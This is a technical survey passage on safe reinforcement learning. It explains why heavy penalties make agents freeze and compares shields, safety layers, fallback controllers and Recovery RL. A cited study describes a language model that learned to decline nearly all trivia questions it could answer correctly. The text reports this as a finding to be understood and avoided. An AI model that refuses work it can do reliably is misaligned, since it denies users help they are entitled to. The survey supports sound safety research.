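# Recovery policies, safety layers, shields and fallback controllers as alternatives to heavy penalties in reinforcement learning

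## Why heavy penalties teach an agent to stand still, and how a separate safeguard differs

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the *state* of its environment (for a robot car, say, its position and speed) and picks an *action*, such as braking. Its *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions. After each action the environment returns a number, the *reward*, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more reward. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, such as arrival, a crash or a time limit. The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from then on, usually with later rewards counting slightly less.

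A reinforcement learning agent discovers that an action is bad by trying it, which is tolerable in a simulator but expensive on a real robot. Designers usually respond by subtracting reward for accidents, but if they subtract a lot, the agent may learn to do nothing. Recovery policies, safety layers, shields and fallback controllers are meant to avoid this. A *task policy* proposes actions to earn reward, and a separate *safeguard* blocks, changes or replaces the dangerous ones. The question for each design is whether it removes the excess caution or only moves it to another part of the system.

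### Two ways of pricing accidents

The simplest way to put safety into the objective is a fixed penalty. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains a car-like robot to get out of dead ends, gives a reward of 500 for reaching the exit and subtracts 100 for a collision and 500 for a crash. It also adds a small bonus for speed and turning because this "discourages freezing". Designers add such a term when the agent might otherwise stand still. However, the bonus rewards any motion, including shuffling back and forth.

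The other common approach keeps reward and accidents in separate accounts. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a second signal, the cost, which is positive whenever something unsafe happens, and sets a budget $d$ for it:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the expected totals of reward and cost under the policy $\pi$. Many algorithms handle the constraint by maximising $J_r - \lambda (J_c - d)$ and adjusting the multiplier $\lambda$ during training, for example by the rule $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0, \lambda + \eta (J_c - d))$ with a small step size $\eta$. The multiplier rises when the expected cost is above the budget $d$ and can fall when it is below. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes $\lambda$ as "a learned price of constraint violation". The policy therefore still faces a penalty, but an adjustable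 one. If $\lambda$ adjusts too slowly, the agent keeps violating the constraint, and if it adjusts too aggressively, the agent becomes overly conservative.

A designer who wants no accidents will set the cost budget $d$ to zero. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) point out in *SB-TRPO* that the multiplier can then rise but never fall, because cost is never negative. If the multiplier climbs too high early in training, while the agent is still clumsy, it stays too high. A positive budget avoids this problem but limits only the average cost. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that it still permits a rare catastrophe on an individual run.

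### The arithmetic of giving up

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, −200 for crashing and 0 for standing still. Early in training, it crashes on 20% of its attempts and reaches the goal on the rest, so moving earns an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 200 = −32. A skilled agent that crashes only 1% of the time would average 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 200 = 7.9, so moving is the right policy once the agent is good at it. But the training algorithm has only the early results, in which moving earns less than standing still. It therefore makes moving less likely, and the agent gets little of the practice that would bring its crash rate down.

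The break-even crash rate $p$ solves $10(1-p) = 200p$, which gives 10/210, or about 4.8%. The beginner must cut its crash rate to less than a quarter of its original value before moving has a positive expected reward. Doubling the penalty to 400 halves the break-even rate to 2.4%. The agent may still learn to move well, because most algorithms force some random exploration and its skill may improve before it learns to stand still, but a higher penalty makes this less likely.

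Lowering the penalty can teach the agent to take too many risks. Suppose a safe arrival is worth 10, and an agent that already drives fairly well can either hurry, crashing 5% of the time, or drive carefully, crashing 1% of the time but losing 1 to the extra time. With a crash penalty of 10, hurrying is worth 9.5 − 0.5 = 9.0 and driving carefully is worth 9.9 − 0.1 − 1 = 8.8, so the agent learns to hurry. Driving carefully is worth more only when the penalty exceeds 15. The beginner keeps moving only when the penalty is below 40, so in this example any penalty between 15 and 40 keeps the beginner moving and makes the better driver careful. But if the beginner crashes half the time, it keeps moving only when the penalty is below 10, and no fixed penalty works for both stages of learning.

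A penalty of the right size is hard to find in practice. Wagner and colleagues describe methods with penalty multipliers as unsafe when the penalties are small, overly conservative when they are large, and highly sensitive to the settings in between. Penalties can also interact with the rest of the reward in unintended ways. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a robot arm has to reach a goal among pillars. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, the policy without an extra reward term for keeping its distance ended up with a 100% collision rate. One plausible reason is that the reward subtracts the distance to the goal at every step, so crashing early stops the deductions.

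If a safeguard catches the beginner's mistakes, a would-be crash becomes a failed attempt worth 0. Moving is then worth 8 from the start and rises to 9.9 with skill, so stopping is never the better choice. The safeguard has to be good, but it need not be perfect. If it misses one crash in ten, moving is worth 8 − 4 = 4. If it misses more than one in five, moving is again worth less than 0 for the beginner. Moving is also worth only 4 if the safeguard catches every crash but blocks half of the attempts that would have succeeded. This loss is much harder to notice because it doesn't cause accidents.

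*Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) offers some support for the idea that harmless failures help an inexperienced agent learn. Most training set-ups for robot navigation treat each collision as a complete failure and restart the episode, which keeps the robot from exploring difficult arrangements of obstacles. Simulated robots reached target success rates with fewer interactions when they were allowed a small number of collisions before the restart. This method doesn't prevent collisions, so a robot outside a simulator still needs something that does.

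### Agents that stopped

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) describes an agent that did almost nothing in test environments that run on the engine of the video game Doom. In one task, Remedy Rush, the agent has a minute to collect health items scattered among harmful ones. On the hardest level, a standard learning algorithm that ignored the harmful items earned a reward of 53.16 at a cost of 68.27. When the researchers subtracted the cost from the reward during training, the same algorithm earned 0.01 at a cost of 0.02. The least valuable health item is worth 1, so the agent collected at most about one item per hundred episodes. Each episode begins with 80 harmful items on the map, so an agent that wandered about would have run into some of them.

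Two methods that worked with a cost budget earned 13.51 and 14.29 on the same level, at costs of about 5 and 4, so the task was not hopeless. On the easiest level, which had more health items and half as many harmful ones, the agent trained with the subtraction still learned a working policy, earning 28.21. This fits the arithmetic above, since a beginner makes fewer costly mistakes on an easy level. In a further experiment, Tomilin and colleagues divided 300 million training steps for one of the budgeted methods evenly among the three levels, from easy to hard. It earned 18.82 on the hardest level, compared with 6.65 when all the training took place there, and they credit the easier start with preventing overly cautious behaviour.

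Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied a closer match to the worked example in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. They trained a language model on trivia questions, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is a fixed penalty. A rational agent answers whenever its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1+λ). The crash example has the same form with λ = 20, which gives a threshold of 95.2%, equivalent to the break-even crash rate of 4.8%.

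Che and colleagues trained a model on a mix of questions where answering everything lost points on average, and tested it on 500 separate questions it could answer well. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering those questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer, it still got 94% to 97% of them right. In a control experiment that removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. The losses on hard questions had therefore stopped it from answering easy ones, which the researchers attribute to shared features that affect the decision to answer. The effect lasts because the learning signal that could restore answering shrinks along with the probability of answering. One run with a larger model did recover, but only after about 6,000 steps in which it almost never answered.

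Methods that enforce a budget without a multiplier can get stuck as well. When no policy within reach of the current one meets the budget, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) makes only updates that reduce cost. Wagner and colleagues construct a small problem where this fails. It is like a junction where one turn is safe and rewarding and the other is dangerous. An agent that still sometimes takes the dangerous turn can reduce its cost either by learning to turn correctly or by avoiding the junction. They show that CPO's updates can never make the agent more likely to go to the junction, so it misses the best safe policy. In their tests on Point Goal, a simulated navigation task, CPO kept 86% of episodes free of violations and scored an average of −1.3, counting unsafe episodes as 0. A multiplier method scored 1.3 but kept only 47% of episodes free of violations.

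### Monitor, intervention and fallback

In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) argue that a single policy optimised both to learn a task and to avoid violations may do neither well, because learning requires wide exploration and avoiding violations requires restricting it. They therefore use a separate policy for each.

Many other designs make a similar split, and *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) describes their common structure. A *monitor* checks whether the task policy's proposed action is acceptable. If it is not, an *intervention* changes or overrides the action. Both rely on a *fallback*, a strategy for staying safe that the safeguard can use when necessary.

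Suppose a car is driving towards a cliff, and its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. From speed $v$ it needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop, which is 40 metres at 20 metres per second. If the car is 30 metres from the edge at that speed, it has not crashed yet, but it can no longer avoid going over. The *safe set* contains only the states from which some sequence of actions can avoid failure for ever. For this car, those are the states where the remaining distance is at least $v^2/10$. Hsu and colleagues call this the maximal safe set, because a designer can also work with a smaller one.

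Suppose the safeguard checks the car every half second and the task policy keeps proposing to hold its speed of 20. At 55 metres from the edge, holding speed until the next check would leave 45 metres, which is enough to brake, so the monitor accepts the proposal. At the next check, holding speed would leave 35 metres, which is too short to stop in. The safeguard rejects the proposal and brakes, and the car stops 5 metres short of the edge. Braking was certain to work because the monitor had confirmed it one check earlier. The safeguard accepts only actions after which the fallback still works, so a working fallback is always available.

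A *least-restrictive safeguard* intervenes only when the proposed action would leave the largest possible safe set. This is ideal in theory, and Oh and colleagues prove that a task policy can learn behind such a safeguard without losing any long-run performance. But engineers can rarely compute the largest safe set. According to Hsu and colleagues, the standard numerical method handles no more than about six continuous state variables, so most real safeguards use an approximation or a smaller safe set. The smaller set can be too restrictive to be useful. For example, if nothing else in the world moves, the states in which a robot is at rest and touching nothing form a valid safe set, but a robot confined to those states can't do any work.

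### Freezing, conservatism and where the caution can go

*Freezing* means standing still, stalling or quitting although a safe way to make progress exists. A car that stops at a cliff with no bridge is not freezing. *Conservatism* is the broader term for avoiding or forbidding actions that would have been safe and useful, and freezing is its extreme case. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that took the motorway exit after failing to merge into moderately busy traffic. A test that checked only for stationary vehicles would have passed those cars because they kept moving, even though they did not get where they were going.

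A safeguard can stop the task policy from freezing and still leave the whole system conservative, for several reasons. The monitor's threshold may be too strict. If the monitor estimates the probability of a crash, a cut-off of 1% rejects many more actions than one of 10%. Its model of the world may also be too pessimistic. If the model assumes wet-road braking at half the true strength, the monitor requires 80 metres of stopping distance where 40 would do, although overestimating the braking strength can send the car over the edge. The correction can be excessive too, such as a full stop where easing off the accelerator would have been enough. Finally, the monitor can accept only states from which the fallback can rescue the car, so Hsu and colleagues warn that a poorly constructed fallback leads to frequent interventions.

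Overriding an action can also make it harder for the task policy to learn from it. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a safeguard turns many different unsafe proposals into the same safe action, they all lead to the same outcome, so the learner cannot tell which was closer to acceptable. Designers may therefore add an *intervention penalty*, a deduction from the task policy's reward each time the safeguard steps in, but this can bring back the original problem. If the safeguard intervenes on the 20% of attempts that would have been crashes and each intervention deducts 50, the average deduction is 10 per attempt. Moving is then worth 8 − 10 = −2 to the beginner, and standing still is again the better choice.

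## Choosing a safeguard: what must be known and what happens to a rejected action

Before building a safeguard, a designer must decide what the system does when the monitor rejects an action. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) reviewed 47 works that guarantee safety both during training and in use, and found three approaches. *Action replacement* substitutes another action that the monitor accepts. *Action projection* finds the acceptable action closest to the proposed one. *Action masking* removes the unacceptable actions before the task policy chooses, so it never proposes one.

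All three rely on a test $\varphi(s,a)$, which equals 1 if the monitor can confirm that action $a$ is safe in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. For a hard guarantee, the test must never pass an unsafe action, but it may reject safe ones. A test that can confirm few of the safe actions therefore makes the system conservative, whichever treatment follows.

### One proposal, three treatments

Suppose a warehouse robot picks a speed between 0 and 2 metres per second, holds it for one second and then picks again. It can stop instantly. Its charging point is 0.8 metres ahead and a wall is just over 1 metre ahead, so any speed up to 1 metre per second is safe, but the task policy proposes 1.6.

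A safeguard that replaces rejected actions needs a rule for choosing the substitute. With a fixed fallback, here stopping, the robot stays where it is. If the task policy always proposes a speed of 1.6 from that position, the safeguard prevents a crash but leaves the robot stuck there forever. Drawing a safe speed at random instead moves the robot half a metre on average. The robot will probably miss the charging point, but the task policy can then act from a new position.

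Projection solves a small optimisation problem:

$$\tilde a = \arg\min_{\hat a} \|\hat a - a\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(s,\hat a) = 1$$

The safe speed nearest to 1.6 is 1.0, so the robot overshoots the charging point and ends up at the wall, where the only safe speed is 0. Krasowski and colleagues saw a similar problem in their experiments. Projection usually picks an action on the edge of the safe range, which often leaves fewer safe actions at the next step. After a few unsafe proposals in a row, very few safe actions may remain.

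Masking is simplest when the agent chooses from a list. Say the speeds are 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, and the task policy $\pi$ would pick them with probabilities of 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 10%. The mask sets the last three to zero and scales up the rest:

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \varphi(s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}$$

The three safe speeds now have probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%, so the robot drives straight to the charging point half the time. If speeds are continuous, a mask can scale the whole range of 0 to 2 down to 0 to 1. A proposal of 1.6 then becomes 0.8, which happens to be ideal, but a proposal of 0.8 becomes 0.4 although it was already safe. The task policy has to learn that the same output produces different speeds in different places.

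The treatments also differ in what they need to compute. A fixed fallback needs one safe action, while random replacement can keep drawing actions until one passes the test. Projection needs a distance between actions, which may not exist for a list such as "open the gripper" and "turn left". Masking must identify most of the safe actions at every step, because an agent limited to one or two confirmed actions is unlikely to find the best one.

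### What each design needs and what it can promise

A learned recovery policy needs examples of violations, because its monitor has to learn what comes before one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends this approach when the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour is easier to recognise than the best way to do the whole task. The proportion of failures among the examples also matters. In a pole-balancing experiment in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learned safeguard allowed more failures when failures were no longer over-represented in its training data.

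A safety layer needs smooth short-term dynamics, meaning that a small change in the action must make a small and predictable change in its effect on whatever the designer wants to limit, such as the distance to a wall. A shield needs a rule precise enough for a computer to check and a finite model, which lists the states and the possible results of each action.

A fallback design needs a trusted controller and a way to predict its path. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, distinguish two ways to check that an action is safe. An explicit monitor uses a formula for the safe set, like the $v^2/10$ metres of stopping distance for the car at the cliff. An implicit monitor simulates the fallback from the predicted state and checks that it stays safe. The formula is usually faster to evaluate, but hard to write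 without making it overly conservative.

The strongest assurance is certainty under a model. It holds only if the model covers everything the real system can do, including disturbances and measurement errors. A probabilistic assurance limits how often failures occur. Krasowski and colleagues put Recovery RL and an early learned safety layer in the probabilistic group, which seems generous. A neural network may estimate a 2% risk, but without a proven bound on the network's error, the designer knows only how well it did in tests. The table lists assurance based only on tests as empirical.

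| Design | What the designer must have | Usual treatment of a rejected action | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery policy | Examples of violations | Replacement by a learned recovery action | Empirical |
| Safety layer | Smooth short-term dynamics, known or learned | Projection | Certain under the model if its errors have known bounds and a safe action always exists; empirical if learned without such bounds |
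| Shield | A finite model and a written rule | Masking or replacement | Certain under the model, or probabilistic if the rule limits the probability of failure |
| Fallback controller | A trusted controller and a way to predict its path | Replacement by the controller's action | Certain under the model if the prediction covers every allowed disturbance; otherwise probabilistic or empirical |

### The benchmark of the three treatments

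Krasowski and colleagues compared the treatments on two simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum upright, and holding a quadrotor drone, confined to a vertical plane, at a fixed point despite random disturbances. For each task they computed one safe set and used it for every treatment. They used five common algorithm set-ups: TD3, SAC and PPO with continuous actions, and PPO and DQN with discrete actions. They trained each configuration ten times.

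No agent with a safeguard violated the constraints. Without one, the three continuous algorithms ended with violation rates of 94% to 96% on the drone task and scores between −0.86 and −0.90, where 0 is best. On the pendulum task, results differed little between treatments. Most scored about −0.07 and almost never had to intervene after training.

The drone task showed larger differences. These are the results for agents trained on the ordinary reward and their own proposed actions. The intervention rate is the share of steps on which the safeguard changed the action.

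| Algorithm | Score, random replacement | Intervention rate, random replacement | Score, projection | Intervention rate, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 | 23% | −0.31 | 47% |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 | 2% | −0.34 | 46% |
| TD3 | −0.19 | 12% | −0.25 | 26% |
| SAC | −0.15 | 5% | −0.20 | 52% |
| DQN | −0.05 | 0% | −0.09 | 12% |
| Average | −0.18 | 8% | −0.24 | 37% |

Masking scored −0.16 with TD3, better than either treatment in the table, but −0.43 with continuous PPO and −0.15 with DQN, worse than either. Replacement with a fixed fallback averaged about −0.23, hardly better than projection, so replacement's advantage in the table may come more from using random substitutes than from replacement itself. Scores also varied so much between runs that the ranking for any one algorithm is unreliable. For example, the −0.13 for discrete PPO has a standard deviation of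 0.16.

Adding an intervention penalty raised the averages to −0.16 for random replacement, −0.19 for the fixed fallback and −0.21 for projection. Which action the algorithm learned from also mattered. When PPO learned from the substitute action instead of the one it proposed, random replacement intervened on more than 80% of steps.

For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacing the rejected action, because replacement is the easiest method to implement and performed best on average. A simple way to do this is to use a fixed fallback action and penalise interventions, though randomly sampled substitutes may perform better where they are easy to sample. For discrete actions, they also found masking easy to implement and effective. They advise against projection unless the designer already has a suitable formulation of the constraints, because small numerical errors can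 leave the optimisation without a solution, in which case the safeguard needs a fallback anyway.

This advice is of limited use for judging freezing, because both tasks reward the agent for holding still at the centre of the safe set, and an agent that barely moves may be doing what the task requires. The benchmark measures how much each treatment disturbs learning when safe behaviour also earns reward, so it cannot show which treatment best keeps an agent moving past a hazard.

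### Where later work confirms or revises the advice

Some independent evidence supports the preference for replacement. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents to compare safeguards that switch to a backup controller with safeguards that make the smallest correction. They found that switching with an explicit formula for the safe set helped learning most. They also warn that an agent trained with any safeguard may come to depend on it.

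Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, accept that replacing a rejected action is often the easiest way to handle it, but object that a random substitute or a fixed fallback ignores what happens next. A robot can get stuck that way, for example in front of its charging point. Their safeguard checks the task policy's plan several steps ahead. If the plan is unsafe, the safeguard simulates safe alternatives and picks the one with the best predicted reward. In grid worlds, even a short look-ahead could be enough to find the best path.

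The advice on masking has changed more. In *Excluding the Irrelevant*, Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) developed masks for continuous actions that work with any convex safe set (one without dents or gaps) whose centre and boundary can be computed. They compared these masks with random replacement, using PPO. In a navigation task where an obstacle blocks the direct route and every step reduces the reward, the best mask scored 18.6 and replacement scored −60.2. On two drone tasks, the masks and replacement scored about the same. The navigation result is more relevant to freezing than the drone scores are, because an agent that stands still in the navigation task keeps losing reward.

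Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking does better when the safe set is not too small. Safe actions made up 70% of the range in the navigation task and about a quarter in the drone tasks. However, the best mask also scored much higher, 1,942 against 235, on a simulated walking robot whose power limit allowed only about 8% of actions. That limit was the same in every state, which may have made learning with the mask easier. On this task, training took 1.6 and 2.7 times as long with two of the three masks as it did for an unprotected agent, 2.5 times as long with replacement, and about 170 times as long with the third mask.

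Projection has also proved more useful than the benchmark suggested. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, compared treating the projection as part of the environment with building it into the policy, so that the training signal passes through the correction. For an algorithm with deterministic policies, building it into the policy worked as well or better when they added a training term for corrected actions, but it needed 3 to 12 times the computation. Their results support intervention penalties in most cases, partly because of action aliasing. But a penalty slightly reduced returns for one algorithm in a navigation task, and large penalties made some agents perform much worse on the pendulum.

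The computing time that projection needs also depends on how it is implemented. In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), training with a predictive safeguard and all the proposed modifications took five times as long as ordinary training. A control barrier function, a formula that limits how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe set, can be much faster to use, but finding a valid one is difficult.

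### A procedure for choosing

The choice can start from the strongest assurance the available knowledge supports:

1. If a finite model can describe the hazard and a written rule can define it, build a shield. Mask a list of actions if the monitor can check them all in time.
2. If not, but a trusted controller exists and its path is predictable, use it as a fallback. Check early whether the system gets stuck after an intervention, and try random or predictive substitutes if it does.
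3. If there is no such controller but the short-term dynamics are smooth, use a safety layer. Decide in advance what it does when no action meets the constraints.
4. If the only resource is a set of violations, or a simulator that can produce them harmlessly, train a recovery policy and treat its safety record as test evidence.

A designer who cannot tolerate a single failure should accept only a safeguard whose safety guarantee is certain under its model, and then check the model against the real system. If several designs qualify, testing them on a task where the agent must pass close to a hazard will reveal more than testing them on one where it can stay near a safe resting point.

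Sometimes none of the four requirements is met. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that hard guarantees require a safety model. If failures do little harm, the designer can use a penalty or a cost budget instead and accept the risk of an overcautious agent. When the harm would be serious, the designer must first acquire the missing knowledge. A simulator can supply examples of violations, and a human operator can act as the fallback while the system collects data.

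Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, show how far a simulator can go without a hand-written model of the dynamics. Their safeguard learns from recorded steps and a measure of harm that is positive whenever the robot breaks a limit. One network learns $Q(s,a)$, the worst harm to expect after an action if the robot then does its best to stay safe. Another learns to turn the proposal $a$ into an executed action $\tilde a$ that keeps this quantity small:

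$$\|\tilde a - a\|^2 + \lambda \max(0,\, Q(s,\tilde a) + \delta)$$

Here $\delta$ is a safety margin and $\lambda$ is a weight that grows during training. If no action is acceptable, ordinary projection has no solution, but this formula still favours the least harmful action. On a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, walking near a protected region, the safeguard reached a 99.95% safety rate and kept 97% of the return the robot earned without it. Zhang and colleagues call the learned test a practical estimate, not a formal certificate. Training it also requires unsafe experience, so a designer who has no simulator and cannot tolerate failure cannot begin with this method. Until the designer has a model, a trusted controller or a supervised source of data, the agent should not learn by trial and error on the real system.

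## Learning a recovery policy from examples of failure

Recovery RL uses records of failures to build a safeguard with two parts, both based on earlier work. The *safety critic* is a neural network that estimates how likely a proposed action is to lead to a violation. The *recovery policy* takes over when that estimate is too high.

### Policies that undo what the task policy did

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) wanted robots to practise without a person resetting the scene after each attempt. They trained one policy to do the task and a second, the reset policy, to return the robot and its surroundings to the starting state. Before the robot takes an action, the algorithm checks $Q_{reset}(s,a)$, the reward the reset policy is expected to earn afterwards. If this is below a threshold, the reset policy takes over. When a successful reset earns 1 and anything else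 earns 0, $Q_{reset}$ is roughly the probability of returning to the starting state. As the reset policy improves, $Q_{reset}$ rises in more states, so the task policy can explore further.

In a simulation where a running robot could fall off a cliff, this method needed about a tenth as many manual resets as ordinary training and earned substantially more reward. In a task where a robot arm pushes a puck, it learned more slowly but eventually earned the same reward with half the manual resets.

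A single network can be badly wrong about states it has never seen, so Eysenbach and colleagues trained several estimates of $Q_{reset}$ and compared rules for combining them. In a small grid world, the agent explored efficiently only if it waited for all the estimates to be low before giving up an attempt. When it stopped on a low average or a single low estimate, it failed to solve the task at higher thresholds. The rule made little difference in the continuous-control tasks.

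Requiring that a robot be able to restore the starting state also rules out some useful actions. For example, a robot that glues two parts together cannot return them to their starting state, although gluing them is safe. Thananjeyan and colleagues object that full resets can be impractical or inefficient, and their recovery policy only has to reach a nearby state with lower risk.

### A critic that predicts violations

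Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, dropped the reset policy and trained a network to predict failure directly. Their method, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), starts in a setting where failures do little harm, such as a simulator, and then moves to the task where they matter. Recovery RL uses essentially the same safety critic:

$$Q_{risk}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{risk}\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{risk}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right]$$

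Here $c_t$ is 1 if the state $s_t$ is a violation and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma_{risk}$ is a discount between 0 and 1. A violation has the value 1. In any other state, the value of an action is the discount times the average value of the next state and action. If a violation is certain to occur in one step, the value is therefore $\gamma_{risk}$, and if it is certain to occur in two steps, the value is $\gamma_{risk}^2$.

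To train the critic, the algorithm takes a recorded step, computes the right-hand side using the network's current estimate for the next step, and adjusts the network to bring its output closer to that value. Over many repetitions, high risk estimates spread backwards from each failure to the actions that led to it.

How cautious the critic becomes depends on which policy chooses the next action $a_{t+1}$. If the records include the agent's clumsy first attempts, a careful step often comes just before a reckless one, so the critic learns that the careful step is dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues reduce this problem by training the critic on the behaviour of the filtered policy, which avoids actions the critic already rates as too risky.

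SQRL samples several actions from the task policy, discards those above a risk threshold and chooses among the rest. If none is left, it takes the least risky one it sampled. Srinivasan and colleagues noticed that these fallback actions typically steadied the robot but limited the reward it could earn for the rest of the episode, which is close to freezing. A simulated four-legged robot learning to run faster fell about 5% of the time with SQRL and about three times as often without a safety critic. When a simulated hand had to rotate a cube, SQRL dropped the cube least often but did the task less well than an unprotected agent. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that the safe policy can be overly cautious on this task.

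### Recovery RL step by step

SQRL also includes the predicted risk in the task policy's objective, weighted by an adjustable multiplier. Recovery RL omits this term, so its task policy optimises only the task reward.

The process starts with offline data, collected before the agent begins to learn the task. The data must include different ways of failing but need not include successes. For navigation, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the agent at random points and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For a task where a gripper must pull a red block from among others, they guided the gripper towards the block and added noise near the end, which made the gripper likely to knock something over.

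The algorithm then trains the safety critic and the recovery policy on these records. The *model-free* version of the recovery policy is a network that learns to output the action with the lowest critic value. The *model-based* version learns to predict the next state, simulates candidate sequences of 5 to 15 actions, and picks the sequence with the lowest total critic value.

Once the agent starts learning the task, the critic divides all pairs of states and actions into two sets at a threshold $\varepsilon_{risk}$, and the switch follows from that:

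$$a_t = \begin{cases} a_t^{task} & \text{if } Q_{risk}(s_t, a_t^{task}) \le \varepsilon_{risk} \\ a_t^{rec} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The algorithm does not check the recovery action $a_t^{rec}$ against the threshold. If every available action is risky, the recovery policy still has to choose one.

After each step, the algorithm updates the task policy, the critic and the recovery policy. The critic estimates the risk of the combined behaviour, in which the recovery policy takes over whenever necessary. Driving towards a wall is therefore acceptable as long as the recovery policy can still turn the robot away. If the recovery policy is poor, the critic rates harmless actions as dangerous. As it improves, the estimated risk falls in many places and the task policy has more freedom.

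### One switching decision

Suppose a robot is passing a post, with a discount of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3, the settings for one of the navigation tasks. The task policy proposes to cut close to the post. Because the robot's movements are imprecise, this has a 40% chance of hitting the post on the next step, which would be a violation with value 1. Otherwise the robot ends up in fairly open space, where the critic's value is 0.1. An accurate critic would give:

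$$Q_{risk} = 0.8 \times (0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.1) = 0.368$$

This is above 0.3, so the recovery policy takes over and turns the robot away from the post. That action leaves a 5% chance of a collision and has a value of 0.8 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.116. On the next step, the task policy can propose an action again.

If the original proposal had carried a 30% chance of hitting the post immediately, its value would have been 0.296, just under the threshold of 0.3, and the robot would have gone ahead. The threshold limits a discounted estimate, not the crash rate over a whole episode.

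### Why the algorithm records an action that never happened

When the recovery policy replaces an action proposed by the task policy, Recovery RL *relabels* the step in the task policy's training data. It stores the proposed action with the reward and next state that the recovery action produced.

In the example, the task policy proposed going straight on, but the recovery policy turned the robot away. Suppose the robot received a reward of −10 for still being far from the goal. If the memory recorded "turned away, −10", the task policy would learn about turning away but not about going straight on, the action it had proposed. If it overrated going straight on, no record would correct the mistake. It would keep proposing that action, the recovery policy would keep turning the robot away, and the robot would make no progress.

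With relabelling, the memory records "straight on, −10". The task policy learns that proposing to go straight on doesn't help, so a detour becomes more attractive. In effect, it learns in a modified environment where a dangerous action has the same result as the recovery action that replaces it. The critic and the recovery policy train on the executed action instead, because they must learn what that action does.

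Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the block-extraction task without relabelling, and the agent rarely succeeded.

Relabelling does not guarantee that the task policy will find the best behaviour. The modified environment changes as the critic and the recovery policy learn, which makes learning hard to analyse. The proof that an agent can learn behind a safeguard without losing performance also assumes that the safeguard is least-restrictive.

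### What the experiments found

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks, with ten runs of each algorithm per task. In three tasks, the agent steered a point around obstacles or through a maze, given the point's coordinates. In a fourth, it received only images of a maze. The other two tasks were block extraction with and without a moving robot arm in the way. Every constraint violation ended the episode.

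They compared it with an unconstrained agent and five safety methods. One method subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation, and another subtracted the critic's predicted risk. A Lagrangian method added the predicted risk to the policy's training objective with an adjustable multiplier, and a variant decreased that multiplier over time. SQRL combined the Lagrangian method with its action filter.

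The main measure was the ratio of successes to violations, which can improve even when an agent succeeds less often. In simulation, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times higher than that of the next best earlier method. The separate counts are more informative. On block extraction, model-based recovery had both the most successes and the fewest violations, so its better ratio there did not come from succeeding less often.

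A further test used a surgical robot, the da Vinci Research Kit. Guided by camera images, its arm had to move to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching plastic obstacles. Recovery RL's ratio was 3 times better than the next best method's. This evidence is thinner, because each algorithm was run only three times and Recovery RL was compared only with the unconstrained agent and the Lagrangian method, not with a fixed penalty.

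Of the methods compared with Recovery RL, the fixed penalty is the most relevant to the problem of agents that learn to do nothing. Thananjeyan and colleagues included it for its "surprising efficacy and simplicity", but they had to tune it for each task, and the best values ranged from 20 to 3,000. Part of that range is due to differences in reward scale between tasks. On block extraction, the results of the penalty and Lagrangian methods depended heavily on the penalty weight, while Recovery RL kept violations fairly low and still completed the task across a range of thresholds and the values of $\gamma_{risk}$ they tried. The comparison somewhat favours Recovery RL, because they chose the discount and threshold to suit it and then reused them for the other methods that had a safety critic.

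Recovery RL did much worse on block extraction without advance training on failures, whereas stopping updates to the critic and recovery policy during the task did much less harm. The full data set for that task had 20,000 recorded steps, of which 363 contained violations. Performance was still good with 1,000 steps and dropped significantly only below that. If the smaller set kept the same proportion of violations, it had about 18 violations.

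### Where Recovery RL fell short

Model-free recovery did much worse than model-based recovery on the two block-extraction tasks. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning several steps ahead compensates for errors in the critic. On the task with the moving arm in the way, Recovery RL also succeeded less often than the most successful alternative. This did not happen on the other five simulated tasks.

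They also checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred:

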